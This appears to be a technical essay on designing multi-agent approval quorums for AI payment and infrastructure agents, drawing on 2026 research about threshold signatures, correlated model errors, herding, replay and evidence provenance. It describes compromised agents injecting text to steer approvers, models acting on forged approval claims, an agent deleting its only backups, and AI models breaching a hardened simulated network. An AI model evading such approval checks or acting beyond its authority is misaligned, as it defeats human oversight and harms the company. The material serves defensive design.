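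The company should worry most about losing shares when the loss would be permanent. It can resubmit a blocked payment, but it can't recover encrypted backups without their key. It could split that key into seven shares, any three of which can rebuild it, so that a thief still needs three shares but the company can lose four.

High thresholds can also conflict with the protocol that creates the key. Torben Pedersen's original design for distributed key generation assumes that *n* ≥ 2*k* − 1, so five approvers can have a threshold of at most three. Benaloh and colleagues show that in a three-of-three group, which exceeds that limit, two dishonest trustees can arrange for one of them to know the whole private key without failing any of the honest trustee's checks. A published security proof for arbitrary thresholds had overlooked this attack. Sound protocols prevent it by requiring a proof of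 knowledge from each approver, so a company that wants a four-of-five threshold should check that its software does the same.

### Weights, vetoes and required roles

It may make sense to give some approvers more votes than others. Suppose one of the five is an ordinary program that compares the invoice with the purchase order, and hidden text cannot manipulate it. The company could give that program three votes and each of the four language-model approvers one, for a total of seven.

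The earlier inequalities still hold if *n*, *k* and *f* count votes instead of approvers. Suppose the program has three votes and the other four approvers have one each. With a threshold of three, the program can authorise a payment alone, so a thief needs only its key. With a threshold of five, the other approvers can't authorise a payment without the program, so if it crashes, all payments stop. Only a threshold of four avoids both problems. An approver with half the votes or more, such as a program with four out of eight, is a single point of failure at any threshold.

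Shamir's cheque-signing company could have this weakness too. In a weighted version, the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, so the president, or anyone who steals the president's card, can sign alone.

Extra shares also add work in large groups. In an abstract on IACR's news page, Agarwal, Babel and colleagues describe a threshold decryption scheme whose communication doesn't depend on the members' weights. For 100 blockchain validators with a combined weight of 5,000, it needs about one-fiftieth of the communication of a simple scheme that treats each unit of weight as a separate member. The company has only seven votes, so it can ignore this extra work.

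A veto lets one approver block an action that the others support. Suppose the company still requires three of five approvals, but one of them must come from the program. At the error rates used above, the share of forged invoices authorised falls from 0.12% to 0.07%, but the share of good requests blocked rises from 0.9% to 10.3%. The veto is worth the extra blocked requests only if the program is much more reliable than the other approvers, which it may well be, since it only compares two numbers.

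A rule can require approval from a particular role without giving any one person a veto, as long as anyone in that role can approve. Payments above $20,000 need approval from three of the five agents and either manager, so they can go ahead while one manager is on holiday. If managers made mistakes at the same rates as the agents, this rule would authorise about 0.01% of forged invoices and block 1.8% of good requests. Requiring both managers, as the company does for changes to the quorum rule, would authorise only 0.0003% of forged invoices but block 20% of good requests. The company changes that rule so rarely that it can accept the delay.

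The gate has to count each approver once, even if it holds several roles. IACR's *Bylaws of the International Association For Cryptologic Research* (2025), in a version put forward for approval that October, give each board member one vote however many roles they hold. Likewise, an approver that serves as both fraud checker and budget checker should count once towards the three required approvals.

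The bylaws also let a majority of those at a board meeting decide, a rule that would be dangerous for agents. A meeting needs more than two-thirds of the members, including proxies, so 17 members of a board of 24 could meet and nine could carry a motion. Removing a board member takes three-quarters of the full board, so absences don't make that easier. A gate should also use a fixed threshold, requiring three approvals however many of the five approvers reply. If it accepted a majority of the replies, an attacker who controlled one approver and disconnected the other four could authorise any payment.

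## Running an approval from proposal to execution

Suppose the payer asks to pay Harlow Metals, a known supplier, $8,400 for invoice 2093. The amount is between $1,000 and $20,000, so three of the five approver agents must agree. The request goes through seven steps:

1. The payer submits the payment in a fixed format.
2. The gate adds an expiry time and a number that it will accept only once, then computes a hash of the whole request.
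3. The gate sends the request to all five approvers.
4. Each approver examines the evidence separately and votes without seeing the other votes.
5. Each approver that agrees signs the hash.
6. The gate checks the signatures, the approvers' roles and the current state of the company's records.
7. The gate makes the payment once and logs the result.

The same steps apply when the server agent asks to install new code.

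### Fixing the action before anyone votes

The request has separate fields for the action, amount, supplier, destination account and invoice number. Approvers can't safely vote on a sentence such as "settle up with Harlow", because the gate may interpret it differently than they do. *Faramesh* (2026) describes software that converts differently worded requests into one standard form. For example, a plain-English request to deploy a payments service and two data records with different field names all get the same hash.

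A standard form also helps the gate detect repeated requests. Xu, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) on 324 pairs of tool calls that had the same effect and 324 pairs that did not. Rules written for each tool cut the share of same-effect calls that passed as new actions from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never treated different actions as the same.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) adds conditions that must still hold after the action. One sample request is to delete backup files older than 30 days, on condition that at least one backup volume still exists afterwards.

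The hash ties each approval to these details. If approvers signed only a request number, a compromised payer could change the destination account after the vote. In 282 test workflows, Xu and colleagues found that checking an agent's authority without binding the details let altered details through every time. Adding a control that bound them stopped every alteration. All the programs have to hash the same bytes, so *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, sorts the fields and removes the spaces before hashing.

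### Keeping the proposer's text from steering the approvers

A compromised payer could claim in a note that the finance manager has already cleared the payment, or tell approvers to ignore a mismatch. He and Yu reduce this risk with strictly typed fields, markers around untrusted text, and a panel that mixes different models, but they accept that some risk remains. The company can also leave out the note, since an ordinary supplier payment doesn't need one, but the approvers still have to read an invoice written by someone outside the company.

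A signature can make models more likely to act on a note without making the note more reliable. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, gave models true and false claims that an action had been approved, with no visible difference between them. When the claim came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and on true claims more often by a similar amount. The gate should therefore not show approvers who else supports a payment.

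### Choosing the voters and giving them evidence

A compromised orchestrator that picks the voters can ask only the approvers it expects to agree. With five approvers, the gate can ask all of them. A larger pool needs a selection rule. In He and Yu's design, the gate reruns the rule before acting and rejects votes from any other panel. Their rule breaks ties using a hash of the request, so a proposer might be able to vary an unimportant detail until it gets a favourable panel. The gate could prevent this by adding a random number to the hash input after the proposer submits the request.

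The approvers then need evidence. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three combinations of model and agent software on the same 100 cases. Given a proposed action and complete evidence, the agents judged 95% to 99% of cases correctly. When they had to collect the evidence, construct the action and carry it out themselves, they succeeded in only 28% to 52% of cases. The second task was harder in several ways, so the gap doesn't measure evidence-gathering alone, but it is still a good reason not to rely on approvers to decide what to look up.

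The payer shouldn't supply the evidence either, because it may be the compromised agent. Ordinary code can run a fixed list of read-only lookups for each approver, covering the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank details. If all five approvers relied on one summary from the orchestrator, a false summary could mislead them all.

### Voting without seeing the other votes

Language models tend to follow each other's votes. In *POIROT* (2026), teams of agents voted on which of them had caused a failure. When the agents read each other's self-assessments before voting, the share of unanimous votes rose from 0–39% to 30–79%, depending on the model and benchmark. In one test, the share of individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20% to 36%, but the group's decision did not improve because the agents now made the same mistakes. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) found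 that the first answer to receive a vote won 54.1% of contests when agents could not see the running tally and 67.8% when they could.

The effect can grow in larger groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on 13 models recommended unfamiliar songs. When agents could see earlier recommendation counts, their choices moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's had in a similar experiment. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were also listed by popularity. Judging an invoice is a different task from choosing songs, but hiding the votes takes so little effort that the company has no reason to take the risk.

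One way to hide votes until the deadline is commit-reveal voting, which *TRUST* (2026) uses for AI auditors. Each auditor first publishes a hash of its vote combined with a random number. After the deadline, it publishes the vote and the number, and anyone can check them against the hash. If the hash covered only the vote, anyone could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. An auditor that commits but never reveals loses a deposit.

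Each approver can instead encrypt its vote for the gate, which the company already trusts to count votes. This prevents a compromised orchestrator from showing early votes to the remaining approvers, which it could do if it held readable votes until the deadline, as *Deliberative Curation* (2026) suggests. Approvers shouldn't see one another's votes afterwards either, because *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that four of six models tended to conform more when voting was public. The votes can go into a log that auditors can read but approvers can't.

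### Making an approval work only once

A valid signature stays valid, so without further checks an attacker could resubmit last month's approved payment. The expiry time limits how long an approval can be used, and the one-use number stops anyone from using it twice within that time. This number, also called a nonce, doesn't have to be secret, unlike the nonces in a threshold signature. *aiAuthZ* rejects messages with timestamps outside a set window (300 seconds by default) and records the numbers it has already received. As Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out, verifying a proof cannot show whether it has been used before, so the gate has to keep its own record.

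The signed request should also name the system it is for, so that nobody can use an approval from the test system on the live one. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* further recommends actions that are safe to repeat. Telling the server agent twice to set the number of servers to 20 still leaves 20 servers, but telling it twice to add five servers adds ten.

One-use numbers don't stop an honest agent from asking for the same payment again. Suppose the bank pays Harlow Metals but its reply gets lost. The payer may conclude that the payment failed and submit a new request, which gets a new number and new signatures. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. In their 10,152 trials with uncertain outcomes, agents from three model families proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of trials. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 46% after a timeout. Controls that tracked only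 individual tokens issued a new token each time an agent repeated a request.

Their remedy is to keep a permanent record of the authorised action, regardless of which token represents it. For the company, that means one payment per invoice. The gate marks invoice 2093 as "prepared" before contacting the bank and "committed" once the bank confirms. Every retry carries the same idempotency key, a label that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted programs at awkward moments, this design never produced a duplicate as long as the receiving service honoured the key. If the company's bank doesn't honour it, the gate must check the account after a lost reply before trying again.

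### What the gate checks

The gate must be ordinary code because language models are unreliable judges of authorisation. Zhu and colleagues gave four models requests with invalid proof of approval. GPT-5.4 and Claude almost never tried to go ahead, but Nemotron did so in 52.1% of trials and Llama 4 Maverick in 54.2%. A program that checked the proofs blocked every attempt, but it still accepts a false claim if enough compromised approvers sign it.

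For the Harlow payment, the gate requires three valid signatures on the current request's hash, each from a different registered approver with the right role. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, requires every relevant party's consent to an action unless the designer explicitly states that one party's is enough. The company's rule follows that default by requiring both the agents' quorum and a manager's approval for payments above $20,000.

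Finally, the gate checks the records again, because they may have changed since the approvers saw them. For example, the company might block Harlow Metals for suspected fraud three minutes after the vote. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, use a similar case to argue that an approval should apply only to the state in which the approvers gave it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies a very short interval, in which web pages change after a browser agent chooses a button but before it clicks.

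In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested defences against this problem on 66 tasks. Together, rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and merging the tools that check and act reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. A gate can be stricter if the signed request includes the supplier record's version number. The gate can then lock the record, compare the versions and, if they match, pay before releasing the lock.

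Version numbers should cover only the records that matter to the decision. He and Yu note that if every change in the system advanced one shared number, two requests under review at the same time would conflict, and the slower one would need a new vote. They recommend separate numbers for separate groups of resources.

### Executing once and checking the result

An approved command can still have effects that nobody approved. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a database update marks an invoice as paid but also triggers an automatic rule that adds a notification. Their system, EffectMatch, runs the command without making its changes permanent, lists everything that changed, and commits the changes only if the list matches what the application approved. They introduced faults into 27 runs of three database tasks. A checker that examined only the submitted commands let all 27 incorrect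 results through, while EffectMatch stopped them all and still completed every correct run.

The company can use this method for its own databases, but it can't hold a bank transfer open for inspection. If the bank's record doesn't show whether the payment matched the request, the gate should log the result as unknown and hold any work that depends on the payment.

The log entry should contain the full request, the votes, the signatures and the result. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, anyone with an independent copy of the latest hash can detect edits to earlier entries. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which surveys signed receipts for agent actions, describes signing inside the agent's own process as the weakest arrangement. It is better for a separate program run by the same company to sign the log entries, and better still for an independent witness to do so.

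### When approvers disagree or don't answer

If three approvers agree and two refuse, the gate makes the payment, because the company chose a rule that tolerates two mistaken refusals. The gate can still send the two objections to the finance manager for review. Once three approvers refuse, the request can't succeed and the gate closes it. If the request expires with two approvals, one refusal and no response from the other two approvers, the gate refuses the payment and notifies the manager. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* also recommends setting time limits according to risk and flagging requests that arrive when reviewers are likely to be away.

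A manager who decides the payment is legitimate shouldn't be able to override a failed check at the gate. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) treats a person's decision as permission for a new action or a rule change, and the new action has to pass the gate again. If the vote failed because Harlow's bank details had changed, the manager would confirm the new details and the payer would submit a new request.

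The gate should limit resubmissions, since repeated tries give an attacker more chances to find wording that works. But an honest agent needs enough feedback to correct its request. Xu and colleagues found that agents under attack safely completed 9 of 100 tasks after a bare refusal, 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when they used the stated reason to replan. A reasonable compromise is to return a short code, such as "supplier record changed", and keep the approvers' explanations in the log. After a second refusal, the gate can send the request to a person.

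### Semantic Quorum Assurance

He and Yu's design, published in June 2026, combines most of these steps for agents that manage cloud servers. It targets commands that an agent has permission to run but that would do serious damage. In one example, an agent short of disk space finds a folder named "active" among the backups. The agent assumes the name refers to backups still being written and deletes the folder, which held the database's only restore points.

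The proposing agent submits an execution contract, which contains the change and the conditions that must hold afterwards. It also submits an evidence chain, a signed record of what it observed, which tools it ran and how it explained its reasoning. A panel of approvers, which the design calls validators, examines both. Each validator has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and runs in a sandbox with read-only files and no network connection except a filtered link to its language model. The control system fetches the records the validator may see and destroys the sandbox after the vote. A compromised validator can still cast a bad vote but can't change a server itself.

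The gate accepts a contract only if it meets six conditions:

1. The panel is the one that the selection rule produces.
2. No two validators have made the same mistakes too often in the past.
3. The approvals carry enough weight. Each counts as the validator's authority multiplied by a confidence score based on its track record.
4. No validator in a critical role has rejected the contract with high confidence.
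5. Every validator's signature is valid.
6. Every vote refers to the same contract, evidence and system state.

As written, the fifth condition requires every panel member to sign, including those that vote no. A single validator that doesn't respond can therefore block an approval, which is the same weakness the IACR election had.

Riskier contracts face stricter limits on shared mistakes and need more weight to pass. The base risk is the largest of three numbers: blast radius multiplied by privilege, a scaled score for irreversibility, and a scaled score for data sensitivity. Missing evidence then increases the total. If *B* is the base risk and *u* the scaled uncertainty, both between 0 and 1, the risk is

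1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *u*).

Suppose deleting a database scores 0.36, 0.8 and 0.5 on the three measures. The base risk is the largest score, 0.8, and an uncertainty of 0.25 raises it to 0.85. Using the largest score instead of the average prevents harmless features from offsetting an irreversible one.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios: 180 about managing programs across servers, 160 about databases and 160 about access rights and network security. They labelled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios to set the validators' weights and estimate how often their mistakes coincided, and the other 400 for testing. The main results cover the 250 safe and 120 unsafe test scenarios, with five runs of each.

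| Method | Unsafe contracts approved | Safe contracts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, no language model | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposer reviews its own contract | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one compact model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The median time to collect and check the votes was 1.45 seconds for low-risk contracts with two validators, 2.36 seconds for medium-risk contracts with four, and 4.12 seconds for high-risk contracts with seven. The validators worked in parallel in sandboxes that were already running.

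### Why the result was 0.3% and not 4.7%

If five independent validators each approved 18.5% of unsafe contracts, a simple majority vote would approve 4.7% of them. Semantic Quorum Assurance did much better than that, for several possible reasons.

The 18.5% baseline probably makes individual validators look worse than they are. In what He and Yu call single-agent validation, the proposer reviewed its own contract. They did not test one separate validator with a specialised role and its own view of the records. Such a validator might have approved roughly 8.4% of unsafe contracts. That was the system's rate in the paper's simulation when the validators' mistakes coincided completely, so that extra votes added little. If five independent validators each had that error rate, a three-of-five vote would approve 0.5% of unsafe contracts.

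A stricter threshold could also account for the difference. If approval took five votes from seven independent validators, each wrong 18.5% of the time, only 0.33% of unsafe contracts would be approved. The real rule weights votes and varies with risk, so this calculation doesn't reproduce it, but it shows that 0.3% is possible without an unusual voting method if validators seldom make the same mistake.

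The validators in the single-model panel apparently did not make independent mistakes. The panel had the same sizes and thresholds as the full system but approved 21.0% of unsafe contracts, slightly more than the proposer alone. When a simulation made its validators' mistakes independent, the figure fell to 4.9%. However, every member of the panel used a compact model, while the full system could also use two frontier models, so some of the gap between 21.0% and the full system's 0.3% may come from stronger models rather than more varied ones.

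He and Yu also removed parts of the system one at a time. It approved 3.7% of unsafe contracts without vetoes and 2.1% without confidence weighting. Replacing the specialised roles with generic ones raised the rate to 14.8%, so telling each validator what to look for seems to matter a lot. Dropping the diversity requirement gave a rate of 6.9%, lower than when every validator had to use the same model, presumably because the selection rule still picked some mixed panels.

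The 0.3% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from two bad approvals in 600 runs, which covered only 120 scenarios built from a dozen families of templates. The scenarios used to tune the system came from the same templates, so the test is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of mistake. It also didn't include attackers who adapted their text to fool the validators, so it doesn't establish how often the panel would resist an attack. It is still good evidence that a specialised, varied panel catches ordinary mistakes better than a proposer checking itself.

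Leaving out the ambiguous scenarios may have improved the result further. These scenarios lacked a fact needed to judge them, such as whether programs that used an old password had switched to the new one, and a careful validator should have rejected them or asked for help. The test set had 30 of them, each run five times, and the paper doesn't report how the system handled those 150 runs. If it approved 10% of them, the share of contracts wrongly approved would rise from 0.3% to 2.3%, and if it approved half, to 10.3%. The other methods would look worse too, so the ranking might not change. But incomplete information is common in real requests, and an attacker can create it deliberately.

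### Agreeing on the reasons as well as the vote

Two approvers may vote yes for incompatible reasons. One might think Harlow Metals has delivered the goods, while the other thinks the payment is an advance. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes H-CSC, a protocol built to certify that agents agree on their reasons.

Each agent submits a verdict, a confidence level, a list of evidence and an explanation. Software turns each submission into a vector, a list of numbers intended to represent its meaning, and compares submissions by measuring the angles between their vectors. If at least 2*f* + 1 agents give the leading verdict for sufficiently similar reasons, the protocol hashes a rounded average of their vectors together with the verdict, and the agents sign the hash. If their reasons differ too much, the protocol can certify the verdict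 alone, and otherwise it aborts. With ten agents and *f* = 2, a certificate needs five signatures.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues prove that checking agents' reasons can't settle more cases than a certified majority vote with the same guarantee. To guarantee that a majority of honest agents favour the verdict, the group with similar reasons must contain more than (*n* + *f*)/2 agents, which is at least seven of ten when two may be compromised. At most three agents can then disagree, so the verdict leads by at least four votes. Two compromised agents can't account for a lead that large, so the vote count alone gives the guarantee. In their tests, both methods certified the same tasks.

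Xu, Ounis and colleagues also found an attack on their own protocol. Of eight honest agents judging a claim about climate change, five said that the evidence was insufficient and three said that it supported the claim. Two compromised agents voted "support", making a five-to-five tie. The published tie-break rule favoured "support", and the protocol issued a valid certificate for it. They now require a lead of at least one vote. That stops this attack, but if the honest agents had split four for "insufficient", three for "support" and one for "refute", the two compromised agents could still have won by five votes to four. The company's rule avoids the problem because it counts only approvals towards a fixed threshold, so a tie or a scattered vote results in no payment.

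Comparing the meaning of free-text explanations worked poorly. Against attackers who kept the correct verdict but corrupted the reasoning, a trained language encoder caught at most 8% of attacks when set to reject 5% of honest explanations. A simpler test of word use caught 38% to 80%. Honest agents' explanations varied so much that the attackers' text didn't stand out. When Xu, Ounis and colleagues made the agents use a tighter output format, honest answers varied about twentyfold less, and the remaining variation was smaller than the change an attack produced. The company's approvers could fill in fixed fields, such as the purchase order number and the quantity delivered, which the gate can compare exactly.

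## Keeping approvers from failing together

If an invoice needs approval from three of five approvers, and each has an independent 5% risk of being fooled by a forgery, they authorise about 0.12% of forged invoices. If a fifth of that risk instead comes from a common cause that makes all five fail together, such as a sentence that fools the model they all run on, all five approve 1% of forged invoices, even though each approver's overall failure rate is still 5%.

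On the other 99% of forged invoices, the approvers fail independently, each with a 4.04% chance. (This keeps each one's total at 5%, because 1% + 99% × 4.04% = 5%.) At least three of them fail 0.062% of the time, so the chance that the quorum authorises a forged invoice is

1% + 99% × 0.062% = 1.06%,

or one invoice in 94 instead of one in 860. An attacker who sends 100 forged invoices now gets at least one paid about 66% of the time, up from 11%.

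| Rule | Forged invoices authorised if failures are independent | With a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 1.01% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 1.00% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

Adding four approvers or requiring all five to agree hardly helps. Reducing the chance of a common-cause failure from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance that three-of-five approval fails to 0.21%, even if each approver is still wrong 5% of the time.

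*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a general version of this. If one cause can make enough approvers endorse the same bad action to meet the threshold, that action is at least as likely to be authorised as the cause is to occur. This holds however many copies of the same approver the designer adds.

### Honest approvers that are wrong

He and Yu's July 2026 paper concerns uncompromised approvers that approve something they should have refused. These approvers sign correctly, answer on time and never vote twice. They are honest in the paper's sense, which means only that they follow the voting rules.

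The limits on the threshold *k* extend the earlier allowances for honest mistakes and offline approvers. Suppose at most *f* of the *n* approvers are compromised. If at most *e* honest approvers are likely to approve the same bad request, safety requires *k* > *f* + *e*. If at most *u* are likely to refuse a good request or not answer, liveness requires *k* ≤ *n* − *f* − *u*. When one of the company's five approvers is compromised and two honest ones may misjudge the same invoice, *k* has to be four, so every real invoice needs approval from all four honest approvers.

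He and Yu illustrate the problem with invented figures for seven approvers, one of them compromised. In a group of seven copies of one model, five honest approvers may make the same mistake and two may fail to support a good request. The threshold must be seven for safety but at most four for liveness, so no threshold works. In a mixed group where two may make the same mistake and one may fail to support a good request, a threshold of five works.

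To find *e*, the company has to count how many approvers wrongly approve each test invoice. Measuring how often pairs of approvers fail together is not enough. In the worked example above, any two approvers fail together on 1.16% of forged invoices. Approvers that only fail alone or in pairs could produce the same figure. Each would still be wrong 5% of the time, but no forged invoice would get three votes.

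He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on votes and signatures can guarantee that an approved action is valid. The same votes could occur whether an invoice is real or forged, and the rule would give the same result in both cases. A guarantee also needs something like a program that can check the fact directly, trustworthy evidence, or a measured limit on shared mistakes.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

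A natural remedy is to run the approvers on models from different developers. It helps less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on several sets of test results. In one set, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The two models have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so using better models as approvers may not keep them from failing together.

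Those models are old, but newer results look similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 80% of the time would have scored 99.6%.

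An approver has only two answers to choose from, so any two approvers that wrongly approve an invoice have made the same mistake. The important thing to measure is how often they are wrong about the same invoice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a measure of this kind. For 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks, it counts how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong, and rescales the result so that 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum.

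They also looked for a way to predict which pairs would share fewer errors. Each of 38 models answered 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, and the researchers used a compression program to compare the answers. Texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. If two texts shrink to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and to 1,500 bytes together, their distance is (1,500 − 1,000)/1,200, or about 0.42. Part of this distance reflects only which characters a model uses, so they repeated the calculation on shuffled text to remove that part.

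The score for shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. When the pairs were sorted by the meaning of their answers instead, the two scores were nearly equal (0.141 and 0.139). A company could use the compression test to choose its models, since the test requires only their output. But even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group vote more reliable.

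Asking each model several times doesn't reveal the shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it, with average consistency scores of about 0.85 and 0.78 out of 1. This is weak evidence because the comparison covered only 46 questions.

All these results come from real models, but the exam-style questions they answered weren't designed to make several models fail at once, as an attacker's inputs would be.

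### Sharing a model or a prompt

The company should still mix its models. If no more than two of the five approvers run on the same model family, a weakness specific to one family can affect at most two votes. In Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu treat the errors of approvers from one family as highly correlated, and possibly identical, unless they have better evidence.

Mixing models doesn't protect against misconceptions that all the model families learned from similar training data. It can also backfire if the company adds a much weaker model just for variety, as the Colombian vote suggests. A developer may update a model without changing its name, so old measurements can stop applying. He and Yu suggest that measurements of a group's shared mistakes typically expire after 30 days, or as soon as any model, source or tool in the group changes.

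A shared prompt can mislead different models in the same way. If all five approvers are told to treat established suppliers as verified, a thief who takes over an established supplier's email account can exploit that instruction in all five. Giving approvers separate roles helps, as it did in Semantic Quorum Assurance, and different people can write the prompts.

However, the people writing the approvers' prompts will probably all work from the same company policy, so their prompts will share its gaps. Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program would fail independently, as some had hoped. They found that the versions could fail together.

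### Sharing a document or a tool

So far, every approver has received the same invoice and the same records. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) argue that such approvers may provide only one independent check, even if they use different models. If the delivery record is false, all five can reason correctly and still approve a payment for goods that never arrived.

Their September 2026 paper proposes a number, the structural epistemic cut, to describe how exposed a quorum is. The designer lists possible faults at the source, such as a false record or a broken lookup tool, and notes which approvers each one could reach. The cut is the smallest number of these faults that together reach enough approvers to authorise an action. Under a three-of-five rule, the cut is one if a single false record reaches three approvers, and three if every fault reaches only one approver.

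The cut a designer calculates depends on how far back they trace each approver's information. If two approvers use different lookup tools that query the same database, one bad entry misleads both, but a designer who checks only the tools will count two separate sources. Finding a missed shared source can lower the cut or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

Adding approvers without raising the threshold can't make a bad action harder to approve. Suppose a false record reaches approvers 1, 2 and 3, and the company adds two more approvers but still requires three votes. The record still reaches the same three approvers, and their votes are still enough to authorise the payment. The new approvers may even create another vulnerable group of three. The company has to change who sees what or raise the threshold, and then hold a new vote. Raising the threshold to four would help in this case,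 but no threshold helps if the record reaches everyone.

He and Yu turn this into a check that a gate can run, called the Dependency-Aware Quorum Controller. If the vote fails, the gate refuses the action as usual. If it passes, the controller uses logs to work out which sources each approver consulted, treats any source it can't trace as shared, and calculates the cut. If the cut is below the required minimum, the gate refuses the action until a rearranged group has voted again. The calculation can be slow for large groups but is trivial for five approvers. The logs are the controller's weak point because false records of where evidence came from could make approvers look more independent than they are.

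A simulation by He and Yu tested the idea with three approvers, two of whom had to agree. When all three shared one faulty source, the group authorised 97.3% of unsafe actions if the approvers had the same model and 96.8% if they had different models. When they had the same model but separate sources, the group authorised 6.7%. Under a three-of-five rule, it authorised 100% of unsafe actions when the fault reached all five approvers, 11.6% when it reached two and 0.2% when it reached one.

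The simulation shows that the program matches the formulas, but it does not measure how real models behave. The simulated approvers were random draws with preset chances of failing when their source was faulty, and "different models" was only a label. The comparison also left out faults in a shared model. Including them would lower the cut of the same-model group to one.

To test real models, He and Yu wrote a benchmark of 120 decisions, 80 unsafe and 40 safe, such as whether to delete a database or grant emergency access. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of an orders database that still has three active queries. The first source falsely reports no queries, while network traffic and the database's own status report show that the copy is in use. He and Yu plan to compare one model with three models, and one shared source with three separate ones. They have fixed the tasks and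 the procedure but have not reported results from real models.

Even good results on that benchmark would need careful interpretation. Each unsafe task has only one corrupted source, and either of the other two gives an approver everything needed to reach the right answer, which is seldom true of real evidence.

### Counting sources instead of agents

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, November 2026) goes further and counts proofs instead of agents' votes. In this design, an agent that wants to change a system submits a proof, a chain of fixed rules that leads from signed observations to a conclusion such as "the main database is not responding". Ordinary code checks each step, and the gate then counts how many valid proofs rest on entirely separate sources.

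Suppose three observations come from separate sources, and three proofs each use a different pair of them. Any two proofs share an observation, so all three count as one. Five agents that rely on one source also count as one, while a single agent with separate proofs from three sources counts as three. If the gate requires *k* separate proofs, *k* − 1 faulty sources can't establish a false conclusion.

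A true conclusion can still lead to a harmful action. If the main database stops responding, it may have crashed, and promoting a backup copy would restore service. But it may be running normally behind a network fault, and promoting the copy would then leave two main databases accepting conflicting changes. The gate therefore keeps each possible explanation until enough separate sources rule it out, and allows only actions that would be safe under all the remaining explanations. If no action qualifies, it runs read-only tests or asks a person.

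He and Yu tested this design with real language models. In a first pilot with five models and 40 cases, the gate blocked every unsafe action but also all 19 repairs it should have allowed. It rejected 140 of the 284 proofs the models submitted. He and Yu then let models correct badly formed proofs and added the read-only tests. They report that the complete system authorised no unsafe action in any test that met its assumptions, though it still blocked some good actions when models left out a proof. They also ran it with a real PostgreSQL database cluster.

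These methods depend heavily on someone writing correct rules, listing the true explanation among the possibilities, and knowing which sources are really separate. He and Yu also labelled all the test cases themselves. All three papers and Semantic Quorum Assurance come from the same two authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

This approach suits the payer's work because a purchase order, a delivery record and a bank statement are structured records that ordinary code can compare. He and Yu themselves consider a conventional program faster, cheaper and more reliable than a language model for small, well-structured decisions.

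### Sharing a network

Five approvers on five servers may still share a network and a directory, the system that controls who can log in to each machine. A UK AI Security Institute test published in December 2026 suggests that such servers should not count as separate.

The institute built a simulated company network named Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it had separate directories for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrator control of the research systems, starting without a login there. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.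 GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, a small sum for a thief who wants to approve payments of up to $20,000.

Some conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored credentials, and no security team was watching. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services from the start, which the institute called "a position of assumed compromise". That mistake makes the test less realistic as a break-in from outside but more relevant here, because an attacker who has taken over one approver's machine also starts inside the network.

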